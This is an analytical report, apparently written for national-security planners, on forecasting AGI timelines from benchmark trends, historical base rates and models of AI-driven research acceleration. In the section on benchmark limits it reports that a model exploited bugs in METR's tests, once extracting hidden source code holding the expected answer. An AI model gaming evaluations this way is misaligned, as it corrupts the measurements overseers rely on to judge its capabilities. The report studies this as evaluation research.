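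The evidence for this is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Epoch AI found that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first "reasoning" models, which are trained to work through a problem at length before answering. The best models without this training gained 6 points a year. GPT-4.5, a very large conventional model, scored 137.6 in February 2025, five points below o1, a reasoning model released two months earlier. If labs had only made the older kind of model bigger, the trend would have looked much flatter. Aschenbrenner could plot trends in compute and algorithms, but he had no comparable trend for unhobbling.

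His boldest claim was that models could do the work of an AI researcher by 2027. AI may already be speeding up research at Anthropic, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), although the company redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. But as of November 2026 the best models still fell short on research tasks that require judgment, and the claim has about a year left to come true.

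### The current measurements

Epoch estimated in May 2024 that the compute used to train frontier models was growing by a factor of four to five a year, somewhat faster than Aschenbrenner's threefold. On the Capabilities Index, OpenAI's o1-mini scored 136.6 in September 2024, with a 90 percent interval of 133.0 to 138.0. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 162.5 in June 2026, with an interval of 159.3 to 165.8. Epoch's newsletter of November 11, 2026 gave Claude Fable 5.2 a score of 174, compared with the roughly 168 expected for the leading model under the trend of 14 points a year. A December 2025 copy of Epoch AI's *Machine Learning Trends* gives a similar rate of 15.5 points a year since the start of 2024, with a 90 percent interval of 13 to 18.

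The intervals of neighboring models often overlap, so the index shows the rise in capability over time better than it ranks the current leading models. Points also have no meaning outside the index, so a 14-point gain does not correspond to any particular job.

METR's measure, explained in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, is easier to interpret. METR hires skilled professionals to do software, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks and records how long they take. It then runs each AI model six times on every task and fits a curve relating the model's chance of success to the human time. The 50 percent time horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50 percent. It measures task difficulty rather than the AI's working time, which is usually several times shorter than a person's.

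| Model | Date | 50 percent time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2019 | 2 seconds |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 50 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | about 5 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours (95 percent interval 5.3 to 66) |
| GPT-6 Astra | reported November 2026 | about a 40-hour work week, on a new set of tasks |

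The doubling time has shortened. In August 2025, the AI safety researcher ryan_greenblatt (2025) put it at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025 in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*. METR published its latest results on November 20, 2026, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026). Faisal (2026) puts the current doubling time at about 3.6 months in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*.

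Forecasters have guessed both too high and too low. Greenblatt had seen reasonable arguments for an eight-hour horizon by August 2025, but GPT-5 reached little more than two hours. In January 2026 the forecaster Ajeya Cotra guessed that the best model would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, with a one-in-five chance of more than about 40. Seven weeks later, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026), she judged that guess much too conservative. The work-week figure from November is near the top of her January range.

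METR's estimate of the doubling time is more reliable than its estimates of the horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalyzed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in the human times. Every variation changed the doubling time by less than 10 percent, but the horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. An error that doubles every horizon shifts the trend line without changing its slope. The slope would change if METR had hired stronger people for the harder tasks, which ErnestScribbler could not check.

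The measurements are weakest for long tasks. When METR (2026) enlarged its task set in January, 31 of the 228 tasks had human completion times of eight hours or more, but METR had measured only five of those times and the rest were estimates. In May it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable on that set. The November set has longer tasks, but most of its human times are also estimates.

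The same proportional increase in task length can also mean different increases in difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks between 2 and 30 minutes long are almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. This means some of the early progress on the chart was easier to achieve than it looks.

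### When month-long tasks arrive

Suppose a planner wants to know when AI will complete, half the time, software tasks that take a person a month. The newsletter Understanding AI counts a month as 160 working hours, which is two doublings from 40 hours in November 2026. Those doublings would take a little over seven months if task length doubles every 3.6 months, or fourteen months if it doubles every seven, roughly the rate METR first measured for 2019 to early 2025.

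The starting point is also uncertain. The table shows what happens if the November figure is off by a factor of 2.3, the error ErnestScribbler found possible in the older data.

| True horizon in November 2026 | Doubling every 3.6 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 92 hours | February 2027 | May 2027 |
| 40 hours | June 2027 | January 2028 |
| 17 hours | November 2027 | October 2028 |

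The dates span 20 months, from February 2027 to October 2028. The same calculation in August 2025, starting from GPT-5's 2 hours 17 minutes, would have given June 2027 at the fast rate and March 2029 at the slow one. At the slow rate from that starting point, models would be at about ten hours by now. A review on the programming blog emptysqua.re, written when Opus 4.6 was the newest model, took the trend to imply month-long tasks between 2027 and 2031.

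None of these dates is a forecast of when AGI will arrive. METR (2026) notes that an AGI would arguably have an infinite time horizon, so growth would eventually have to be faster than any steady doubling. The results of the best-known forecasting model that assumes this, from the AI Futures Project, depend heavily on how sharply the curve bends upward, and there is little data on that. A planner can use the method for the next one or two doublings, but beyond that the forecast depends mostly on the assumed shape of the curve.

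### Power, chips, data and money

Any of the inputs to AI training could run short. In *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (2024), Epoch AI concluded that training runs of about 2 × 10²⁹ operations, or 5,000 to 25,000 times the compute used to train GPT-4, would probably be feasible by 2030. It found that electric power was the tightest limit, followed by chip manufacturing. On this estimate, physical limits could slow the trend over the next few years but would not stop it on their own.

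Money may become the limit sooner. Aschenbrenner estimated that a hundredfold increase over GPT-4 requires a computing cluster costing tens of billions of dollars, and a thousandfold increase one costing $100 billion or more. Segal's *The AI Balance of Power*, a piece for the Council on Foreign Relations, puts all private AI investment in the United States in 2024 at about $109 billion. Threefold annual growth amounts to about tenfold every two years, so a lab with a $100 billion cluster at the end of 2027 would need roughly a trillion dollars by the end of 2029 to stay on trend, less any savings from cheaper chips.

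If spending stopped growing, better algorithms would still raise effective compute, but by about threefold a year instead of tenfold, and probably by less because researchers need compute to test new methods. If task length keeps pace with effective compute, its doubling time would lengthen from 3.6 months to a little over seven, close to the slow column in the table. A planner who expects spending growth to stop therefore has reason to use the later dates, but not to expect progress to stop.

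Aschenbrenner warned that progress would plateau without a new approach, because labs had already trained on much of the internet and repeating the same text stops helping after about 16 passes. Labs found a new approach in reinforcement learning, which lets a model practice on problems and rewards it for correct answers. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), summarizing MIT Technology Review, credits this training with the gains in coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. This training is harder to apply when success is poorly defined or slow to confirm.

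### How much the benchmarks overstate usefulness

Labs train their models on the kinds of tasks that METR measures. *How to game the METR plot* argues that labs concentrate on cybersecurity and machine learning problems for commercial reasons, so gains there may not carry over to other work. It does not accuse them of targeting the chart. It also notes that only 14 tasks in METR's old set covered the range that mattered most, so one or two extra successes could considerably lengthen a model's measured time horizon.

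Models also cheat on tests. In June, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol exploited bugs in METR's tests more often than any public model METR had evaluated with the same setup (METR, 2026). In one task it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. The measured horizon depended heavily on how METR scored such runs.

Models that lead on benchmarks can still fall short on real work. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that Epoch AI tried six models on tasks from its own work. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, including the two that lead its own index. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Kapoor told MIT Technology Review that he was not surprised. But a year after METR rated every model "clearly below the bar"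 at designing evaluations, Anthropic's Opus 5.5 was rated "borderline above the bar."

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, reported the largest gap. He compared forecasts based on METR's chart with OpenAI's and Google's data on their internal tasks. At 80 percent success, the forecast horizons were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. The internal horizons were about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after an adjustment, and nine minutes at Google.

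Part of that gap comes from what each figure measures. METR's tasks are self-contained, and the people whose times set the human baseline start with no background on them. An employee who knows the project would finish faster, so METR's hours overstate how long that employee would need for the work the model can do. Naam also compared the internal data with projections from Epoch's index rather than direct measurements.

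Even at face value, a factor of 33 is about five doublings, which would put real work a year and a half behind the chart at the fast rate and three years behind at the slow one. That would delay the concerned camp's dates without refuting them. Naam's more damaging finding is that the internal horizon at OpenAI grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the forecasts did. If that continues, the gap will keep widening and no fixed delay will correct for it, but four months of data from one company cannot settle whether it will continue.

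### The Lawfare case against AGI by 2027

Trent Kannegieter replied to Aschenbrenner within two months in *AI Timelines and National Security* (2024). He argued that expecting AGI by 2027 required several leaps of faith, namely that models can reason, that data will not run short, and that researchers will solve hallucination, in which models produce false but plausible statements. He thought these problems could be solved, but not in three years.

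His evidence on reasoning has held up worst. He cited GPT-4's failure to multiply long numbers and its era's low scores on the ARC puzzles, which test abstract reasoning on unfamiliar problems. The top score was 43 percent, while people averaged 84 percent. Models have since mastered two harder versions of ARC. He was right that scraping more text would not be enough, but he also doubted that artificial data could fill the gap. In mathematics and programming, practice on problems whose answers can be checked has filled much of it.

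His argument about reliability has held up better. He pointed out that nobody would get into a self-driving car that was only 90 percent accurate, and that a research bot that builds on its own fabrications soon becomes useless. METR's headline figure is for 50 percent success. That may be enough for an attacker who can keep trying without penalty, but not for an intelligence analyst whose report goes to a minister.

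Kannegieter made the objection that has held up best almost in passing. Aschenbrenner had used AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best Go players, as a model for training general intelligence. Kannegieter replied that every game of Go ends with a clear winner, while most real tasks have no such signal. In November 2026, METR found a very similar divide between work that a computer can check and work that needs judgment.

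### Horowitz and Kahn's list, fifteen months on

In September 2025, Horowitz and Kahn thought the best models still had many of the weaknesses of 2022 models. They listed shallow reasoning, brittle generalization, hallucination, and a lack of long-term memory, continual learning and genuine metacognition (a system's grasp of its own thinking).

Two results from November 2026 bear on that list. The first is the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that mathematicians had failed to prove since 1859. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, found the proof with the company's model Claude and released it on November 20. He guided the approach but said he was "far outpaced" by Claude near the end, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The proof is 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language in which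 a computer checks every step. The Lean community certified it on November 21.

The second result is on ARC-AGI-3, which tests models in unfamiliar environments. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, people could solve every environment and the leading models scored under 1 percent. In November, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100 percent with a setup adapted to OpenAI's models and 70.3 percent with the standard one, according to ARC Prize figures that Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026).

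| Weakness listed in 2025 | Late-2026 evidence | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Shallow reasoning | Proof of the Riemann hypothesis | Little, where a computer can check the answer |
| Brittle generalization | ARC-AGI-3 scores up from under 1 percent to at least 70 in eight months | Dependence on the setup, and failure to meet Epoch's employee standard |
| No long-term memory | Week-long tasks at 50 percent success | Mostly open, since METR's tasks are self-contained |
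| No metacognition or continual learning | Weak results on METR's judgment tasks, which are only an indirect test | Open |
| Hallucination | Lean rejects any false step in a proof | A serious problem wherever no such checker exists |

METR's tasks do not test the kind of memory a new analyst builds over months of learning which sources exaggerate and which colleagues to ask. A task that takes a person 40 hours may take a model far less time, and the model has everything it needs at the start. The tasks also involve no collaboration, though most human projects that last months do.

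Claude still hallucinated when it used Lean, but the proof checker caught every false step, so the errors did no harm. Some security work has a rough equivalent, since an exploit either opens the system or doesn't, but there is no such check for an assessment of what Beijing will do next spring.

### What a skeptic may still hold

Skeptics can no longer defend the claims that language models merely match patterns, that progress has stalled, or that late-2026 systems have the same weaknesses as those of 2022.

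Skeptics can still argue that progress on checkable work is weak evidence of how fast AI's judgment will improve. METR has too few judgment tasks to fit a trend, so any claim that AI will master them within two years, or that it will take twenty, is a guess. Skeptics may also expect spending to hit a ceiling around the end of the decade, or point out that earlier waves of enthusiasm for AI ended in disappointment and that institutions adopt new technology slowly.

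Segal's position is defensible for a security official. He wrote that superintelligence could arrive in three to five years if the scaling laws hold, and that this is "not a given." An official who takes that view still needs evidence to help decide the question. The most useful is the figure Naam drew on, the length of task that a lab's own employees can hand to a model at 80 percent success. If that length began to double every four months at OpenAI and Google, the strongest remaining objection to the trend would no longer hold. If it stayed below an hour through 2027 while the public charts kept rising, Aschenbrenner's forecast would have failed for AI research, the work that mattered most to it.

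## Choosing a base rate from earlier technologies

The trend in AI capability supports forecasts one or two doublings ahead. For anything further off, an analyst also needs a base rate, meaning how often something similar happened in comparable past cases. The two camps compare AI with different technologies, which explains much of their disagreement.

### From a class of cases to a number

The question has to specify an event and a date, such as "AGI exists by the end of 2031." The analyst then sets a rule for which past cases count, preferably before looking at how they turned out, and calculates how often a comparable event occurred in those cases.

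AGI has never occurred, so its raw frequency is zero. Using that frequency as a probability would make every first event impossible. The usual fix is Laplace's rule of succession. If an event has not happened in *n* years, the rule gives a chance of *m* / (*n* + *m* + 1) that it happens within the next *m* years. The rule assumes that the yearly chance is constant and that the analyst initially had no idea what that chance was. For the five years to the end of 2031, the result depends on when the count begins.

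| Count begins | Years without AGI | Chance by the end of 2031 |
|---|---|---|
| 1956, the Dartmouth workshop that founded the field | 70 | 7% |
| 2012, the start of the deep learning boom | 14 | 25% |
| 2022, the release of ChatGPT | 4 | 50% |

The facts about AI are the same in every row. The last row is the weakest because, with only four years of data, the rule's result mostly reflects its starting assumption. The first two are both defensible. A skeptic can say that people have been trying to build thinking machines since the 1950s, and a concerned analyst can answer that for most of that time they lacked the computing power to have any chance. The starting estimate should therefore be a range, roughly 5 to 25 percent.

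### The comparisons each camp prefers

Skeptics usually class AI as a general-purpose technology, the kind that spreads through most of the economy over decades. This comparison is little help in predicting when AGI will arrive, because it concerns the delay between an invention and its effects. The length of that delay also depends on the starting date. Horowitz and Kahn count electricity from Franklin's experiment, well over a century before most homes had outlets. They also mention Tesla's alternating current in the late 1880s, and counted from then, the delay was only a few decades. The analogy provides no rule for deciding whether AI's equivalent of Franklin's experiment came in 1956, 70 years ago, or with ChatGPT, in which case the delay has barely begun.

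Analysts also draw opposite conclusions from the same reference class. American Global Strategies (2026), a consultancy, contrasts AI with nuclear weapons, which gave a few states a temporary advantage, and calls AI "inherently general-purpose." It concludes that this breadth raises the stakes of the race with China. Horowitz and Kahn also start from AI's breadth but conclude that there is no finish line to race to.

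Webster reports that skeptics also compare AI to investment bubbles such as the dot-com boom, and that they reject comparisons with nuclear weapons because real-world deployment of AI is so slow.

Concerned analysts often compare AGI to the atomic bomb, which went from a laboratory result to a weapon in under seven years. Others argue that AGI has no reference class because no earlier technology could improve itself. If they are right, history provides no usable base rate, and forecasts have to rest entirely on direct evidence about AI. That would remove the skeptics' reason to start from a low probability, but it would not justify starting from a high one.

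### Atomic energy: forty years of false alarms, then a bomb

The history of atomic energy supports both camps, depending on how far one follows it. *Nuclear Fission* (Badash, Hodes and Tiddens, 1986) traces predictions of atomic power back to the discovery of radioactivity. In 1900 the chemist Henry Carrington Bolton wondered whether disks of radium would light bicycles. Newspapers claimed that an ounce of radium could drive a car around the earth, but no such power source appeared.

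By 1933 the leading physicists had grown tired of discussing atomic energy. Ernest Rutherford said that anyone who expected to use it "with the means at present at our disposal" was talking moonshine. According to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, Einstein and Niels Bohr also doubted that practical use was near. Rutherford had earlier used a base rate to reassure a friend, arguing that if atomic disintegration were feasible, "it should have happened long ago on this ancient planet."

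Laplace's rule would have supported a less dismissive forecast. Applied to the 39 years without atomic energy from 1900 through 1938, it gives a 15 percent chance of achieving it by the end of 1945. At the end of 1938, Otto Hahn found that uranium splits when it absorbs a neutron.

The physicist Leo Szilard thought of a nuclear chain reaction in 1933 and held a secret patent on it. According to his reminiscences in *The Intellectual Migration*, he wrote to the British Admiralty on December 21, 1938, to withdraw the patent because he could not make the process work. He heard about fission in January and cancelled the withdrawal. On March 3, 1939, he and Walter Zinn needed one afternoon to observe the neutrons that a chain reaction requires.

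Badash and colleagues found that even then, most nuclear physicists thought the next generation would be the one to build a weapon. The first bomb exploded in July 1945.

*When Leo Szilard Saw the Future*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, uses this history as a warning about superintelligence. It moves quickly from Szilard's idea in 1933 to a conversation in which Enrico Fermi called a chain reaction a "remote possibility" and, when pressed, put the chance at 10 percent. Isidor Rabi replied that 10 percent is not remote if people may die of it. But that conversation took place in early 1939, after fission was known. The historian Alex Wellerstein examines the original patent on his blog, Nuclear Secrecy, and finds that it relied on particles nobody had observed and named no element that would work. He concludes that dismissing Szilard before 1939 would have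 been reasonable.

The useful question for AI is whether 2026 is more like 1934, when Leo Szilard filed a patent on the nuclear chain reaction, or March 1939, when an experiment showed that uranium fission releases the neutrons needed to sustain one. The evidence for AGI is far stronger than Szilard's was in 1934, since AI systems already do much of what forecasters once only imagined. But nobody has run an equivalent of the 1939 experiment for AGI.

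### The Soviet bomb: too late by four years

In October 1946 the CIA's analysts expected a Soviet atomic bomb between 1950 and 1953. In their July 1948 *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project*, they told President Truman that mid-1950 was "remotely possible" and mid-1953 was the most probable date. The Soviet Union tested its bomb on August 29, 1949. Burr (2009), who edited the declassified documents, notes that analysts repeated the 1953 date on September 20, three weeks after the test and three days before Truman announced it.

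The CIA's director told Congress that the agency's forecast of the Soviet bomb was off by only "a few months." That was roughly true of the earliest date it gave but badly wrong for the most probable one. Steury (2005) observes in *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* that three years of further analysis had made the forecast more precise but less accurate.

Steury blames the comparison the analysts used. They based their timetable on a reference class of one case, the American project, which differed from the Soviet one in important ways. The Soviets had spies, German scientists, published American information and the certainty that a bomb would work. A country or company that follows a pioneer in AI has similar advantages, so the pioneer's pace is a poor guide to how long the follower will take.

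### The missile gap: too many by a factor of six to twenty

Eight years later American intelligence made the opposite mistake. After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in 1957, American analysts projected in a national estimate that the Soviets could have 500 operational intercontinental missiles between mid-1960 and mid-1961. The Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny* points out that such figures described what Moscow could deploy, but people in the public debate treated them as predictions.

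The February 1960 estimate is fairer to score because it gave a probable figure of 140 to 200 launchers by mid-1961. In September 1961 the intelligence agencies counted 10 to 25, and even that was somewhat high. The CIA's *History of the "Missile Gap"* (1970), which contains a secret review by Howard Stoertz, says the Soviets had probably decided in 1958 to build only a small force of their cumbersome first missile and wait for a better one.

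The Americans had good evidence on the missile's range and performance and did not overestimate the technology. They had very little evidence on production, so they assumed that a state with a powerful new weapon would build it as fast as it could. Skeptics can fairly cite this as a case where a real capability took longer to matter than its discoverers feared, but it is not evidence about whether AGI will arrive.

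### Drones in Ukraine: a forecast that was half right

Drones are a less clear case of experts underestimating a technology than they seem. In 2016 Michael Horowitz, Kreps and Fuhrmann wrote in *Separating Fact from Fiction in the Debate over Drone Proliferation* that drones would not be decisive in wars between states because air defenses could shoot them down. Horowitz, who now argues against racing for AGI, and his co-authors limited the claim to "current-generation" drones, as they explained in War on the Rocks, and expected the greatest effects to come later.

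In spring 2022, as Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine was beginning, Calcara, Gilli and colleagues (2022) published *Why Drones Have Not Revolutionized War*. Their detailed study of three recent wars covered only drones weighing more than 600 kilograms. They advised policymakers to be cautious about calls for radical changes to military forces.

Ukraine then built about 2.2 million small drones in 2024, according to OSW (2025), a Polish research institute that expected it to build more than 4.5 million in 2025. By January 2026, Latvian intelligence attributed 70 to 80 percent of casualties on both sides to drones. Its report also found that drones had made a strategic breakthrough less likely (AzVision, *Drones caused 3 out of every 4 Ukraine war casualties*, 2026).

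The forecast that drones would not decide wars between states has held so far. The practical advice has held up less well, because an army that followed it in 2022 would have been short of the weapon that now causes most of the casualties. Experts still disagree about what to call the change. CNAS's *Evolution Not Revolution* (2024) judged it evolutionary, while Davis's *Drones and the Changing Character of War* (2025) says cheap drones have transformed the character of war.

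### What the list can and cannot show

| Forecast | Made | Outcome | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radium will power vehicles | 1900s | No usable power by 1938 | Too optimistic |
| An atomic weapon is a generation away | 1939 | First bomb in 1945 | Much too slow |
| Soviet bomb most probable in mid-1953 | 1948 | Tested August 1949 | Nearly four years too slow |
| 140 to 200 Soviet missile launchers by mid-1961 | 1960 | 10 to 25 or fewer | 6 to 20 times too high |
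| Drones will not decide wars between states | 2016 | No breakthrough by 2026, but most casualties | Right on the question asked |

The table leaves out two famous warnings, one of a "cyber Pearl Harbor" and the other of a "revolution in military affairs," the idea that precision weapons and networks had transformed war. Lindsay argues that talk of cyber threats exaggerates catastrophic attack and neglects everyday espionage, and the political scientist Stephen Biddle made a similar complaint about the revolution in military affairs in 2004. Both critics may be right, but the warnings seldom came with a date or a quantity, so nobody can count them as failed predictions.

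The list cannot yield an error rate either, because historians remember these estimates for having gone wrong or for still being disputed, and they rarely write about the hundreds of routine forecasts that came true. Planners can still learn from it that alarmed and complacent forecasts have both been badly wrong, sometimes at the same agency within fifteen years. In 1946 the CIA's own analysts called any ten-year estimate of Soviet production "at best educated guesswork."

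### The record of AI forecasts

AI forecasts have missed in both directions too. Earlier booms produced so many unkept promises that in 2002, as Horowitz and Kahn recall, the head of an MIT AI laboratory jokingly defined the field as whatever was "almost implemented." The earliest date in the AGI forecast that Senator Blumenthal cited in September 2024 has passed without AGI, and the length of task GPT-5 could complete fell well short of what some forecasters had expected.

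Recent forecasts have more often underestimated AI progress than overestimated it. Webster, who doubts that AGI is near, conceded in August 2025 that AI advances had "consistently outstripped experts' forecasts." Cotra called her January 2026 forecast of task length too conservative seven weeks after making it. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 study, the median member of each group thought AI unlikely to solve novel mathematical problems by 2030, and the group more worried about AI gave it the lower chance. Claude's proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which the Lean community certified as correct in November 2026, came four years before that date.

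These forecasts cover one to seven years and mostly concern performance on defined tasks. Nobody can yet score the forecasts that matter most to the dispute, those about AGI itself or its effects on states. A forecaster who was too cautious about AI progress in mathematics may still be right that institutions will change slowly.

### Combining a low base rate with strong evidence

Bayes' rule shows how far new evidence should move a starting estimate. It works with odds.

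Odds after the evidence = odds before × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the chance of seeing the evidence if the claim is true, divided by the chance of seeing it if the claim is false. A prior of 5 percent is odds of 1 to 19. Multiplying those odds by a likelihood ratio of 19 gives even odds, or 50 percent, so a higher ratio is needed to go above 50 percent.

Suppose the claim is that AGI will exist by the end of 2031, and the evidence is the rise in AI capability up to late 2026. If AGI is coming that soon, a steep rise by now is perhaps 95 percent likely. To get a likelihood ratio above 19, the analyst must also believe that such a rise would appear less than 5 percent of the time if AGI does not arrive by then. A skeptic could reasonably say 30 percent, because training on problems with checkable answers can raise scores for years without producing good judgment. The ratio is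 then about 3, which raises the estimate from 5 percent to 14 percent.

| Likelihood ratio | From a 5% prior | From a 25% prior |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 14% | 50% |
| 10 | 34% | 77% |
| 30 | 61% | 91% |

Evidence that moves an analyst from 25 percent to even odds moves one who started at 5 percent to only 14 percent. Two analysts can therefore read the charts identically, update correctly and still be far apart. Only evidence that is much more likely under one hypothesis than under the other would bring them together.

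In one of the two intelligence failures, American monitors detected nearly every successful Soviet missile test, and analysts gave the tests far too much weight in estimating how many missiles the Soviets would build. The tests were strong evidence that the missile worked. But the Soviets would have tested it whether they meant to build 20 or 200, so the tests had a likelihood ratio near 1 for the number planned.

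Analysts made the reverse error with the Soviet bomb. In January 1947 a source at a chemical plant in Bitterfeld, in eastern Germany, reported that it was shipping 30 tons of distilled calcium a month, while the United States made 3 to 5 tons a year. Calcium that pure, in that quantity, had no use outside uranium production. According to Steury, calculations from the report implied up to 60 tons of uranium metal a month, but analysts set that estimate aside because prewar geological surveys indicated that the Soviets lacked the ore. The calcium shipments would have been very unlikely if the Soviet program had been small, so they should have outweighed the prior.

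Most AI benchmark records are like the missile tests. People on both sides now expect new records, so each one should change an estimate only slightly. An AI that ran a long research program well without human direction would be more like the calcium, because few skeptics expect to see that soon.

Analysts can also easily count the same evidence twice. Three results that each have a likelihood ratio of 3 multiply to 27 only if they are independent, and ten benchmark scores from one model are nearly a single observation. The choice of reference class can hide the same error. An analyst who starts the count in 2012 because deep learning has worked so well has already used the trend to choose the 25 percent prior, so updating that prior on the whole trend counts the evidence again.

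### Common mistakes

The most common mistake is to count only failed predictions, which can make either side look foolish. Forecasts of radium-powered bicycles and a Soviet missile lead discredit alarm, while Rutherford's dismissal of atomic power as "moonshine" and underestimates of how soon Stalin would get the bomb discredit doubt. The technologies skeptics most often cite, such as electricity and the combustion engine, have a subtler version of this problem. They were chosen because they succeeded, so they can show how slowly successful technologies spread but not how often promising ones succeed.

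People also choose the reference class after reaching the conclusion. A good check is to ask whether the analyst would have accepted the same class if it had supported the opposite conclusion. In a staff paper, the writer can state the rule for including cases, the base rate it produces, and the base rate from the class the other camp would choose. If the recommendation is the same under both rates, the choice of class does not matter for that decision.

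The third mistake is to treat a bubble in share prices as evidence about capability. Naked Capitalism's *The AI Bubble and the U.S. Economy* argued in October 2025 that language models had reached "peak GenAI," with returns to scaling falling fast, and that an AI bubble was about to burst. Capability has since risen faster than its earlier trend, so the first claim has held up poorly, at least as a forecast of what the models could do. The bubble could still burst, but that wouldn't show that capability had stalled, just as the internet kept spreading after dot-com shares collapsed in 2000.

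Share prices reflect what investors expect to earn, which depends on competition and costs as well as on what the technology can do. Webster notes that the cost of running a model as good as GPT-3.5 fell 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024. That decline helps users but may hurt investors who paid high prices for shares in companies selling the service. A crash should still lead analysts to lower their forecasts of progress toward AGI, because it would cut the money available for chips and data centers. But a change in share prices does not show that existing models have become more or less capable.

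## Estimating how far AI speeds up AI research

Using a base rate from earlier technologies assumes that people do the inventing. AI research automation, in which AI systems do the work of AI researchers and engineers, could make that assumption false, because each better system would help build the next. The *AI 2027* scenario depends on such automation.

The size of the speedup matters to planners because the Pentagon starts preparing a budget about two years before it can spend the money. If AI progress ran at ten times today's pace, those two years would bring twenty years of progress at the present rate, and the threat assessment behind the budget would be out of date before Congress voted on it. At twice today's pace, they would bring four years of progress, which would be awkward but manageable with frequent revisions.

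### The loop

In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) explain the mechanism in detail. They define an intelligence explosion as AI-driven research that compresses years of progress into months or less. Their co-authors include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft.

AI first takes over pieces of the work, such as writing the code for an experiment, running it and proposing what to try next. The effect is like hiring more researchers. The extra research leads to better algorithms, which make the next system smarter or more efficient, and a more efficient system lets the same chips run more AI researchers. AI can also help design better chips, but chip factories take years to build, so the debate concentrates on software.

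Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's chips can generate about 10¹³ tokens (fragments of words) a day, and that a model uses about 500,000 tokens on a research task that would take a person a working day. Dividing the first figure by the second gives the equivalent of 20 million researchers, with a factor of ten of uncertainty either way, compared with the thousands that leading companies employ. The calculation assumes AI that matches expert researchers at today's running costs, which nobody has yet.

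### Whether the loop grows or fades

Adding researchers speeds up progress less than proportionally, because the easy discoveries are made first. Economists measure this with the returns to research effort, or *r*, which is the number of times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of research effort. If AI does all the research, doubling efficiency also doubles the number of AI researchers. Each doubling then takes less time than the last if *r* is above 1, and more time if *r* is below 1.

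In the usual model, the growth rate of software efficiency is proportional to A^(λ − β), where A is the current level of efficiency, λ measures how much additional researchers contribute, and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. The ratio λ/β is called *r*. Chan and colleagues average estimates by Ho and Whitfill for three subfields of AI research, which gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. They start from a recent estimate that software improvements double training efficiency every 4.5 months. The table compares their case with two hypothetical ones.

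| λ and β | *r* | Each doubling, compared with the last | Time for nine doublings | Pace at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 and 1.00 | 0.8 | 15% longer | 75 months | 0.3 times the starting pace |
| 1.00 and 1.00 | 1.0 | the same | 40 months | unchanged |
| 1.40 and 1.01 | 1.4 | 24% shorter | 17 months | 11 times the starting pace |

In the bottom row, a year's worth of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks by the end.

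The central estimates of *r* for the three subfields range from 1.2 to 1.9, but the 90 percent intervals are 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71 and 1.07 to 3.21. Two of the three include values below 1, so the data do not rule out a feedback loop that fades.

The estimates may also be off. Labs were adding computing power quickly in the years the data cover, and some of the progress credited to researchers may have come from the added chips, which would make the true *r* lower. The estimates also leave out improvements that labs make after the main training run, which would make it higher. And they measure research effort by how many people publish papers, which could mislead in either direction. Economists have checked this kind of model only against growth of a few percent a year, and taken literally it predicts infinite progress in finite time. It is reasonable to treat *r* as somewhat more likely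 than not to be above 1. The 17 months are an illustration and begin only once AI does all of the research.

### Scarce chips and slow experiments

Testing an idea takes computing power as well as thought. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, ask how far each can substitute for the other. If neither can, a million AI researchers sharing the chips that a few thousand people use now would spend most of their time waiting to run tests, but if thought can replace computing power, they could make up for the shortage of chips by designing smaller tests and choosing them better.

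On the limited data available, a software-driven explosion is impossible if experiments have to grow in step with the largest training runs. Better algorithms reduce the compute needed for experiments and for training runs in the same proportion, so they don't remove the problem. Nobody knows whether experiments do have to grow that much. Researchers can already predict some large-scale results from very small tests. But the transformer, the design behind today's language models, shows only a modest advantage at small scale, so a lab that ran only small tests might have passed it over.

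OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) contains a hint that chips are already scarce. In August 2026 the company restricted work on its Astra model for security reasons, and over the following week the chips assigned to Astra-class models in the workloads it analyzed fell by 59 percent. Work on other models took up about 85 percent of the freed chips, so researchers evidently already had other uses for them.

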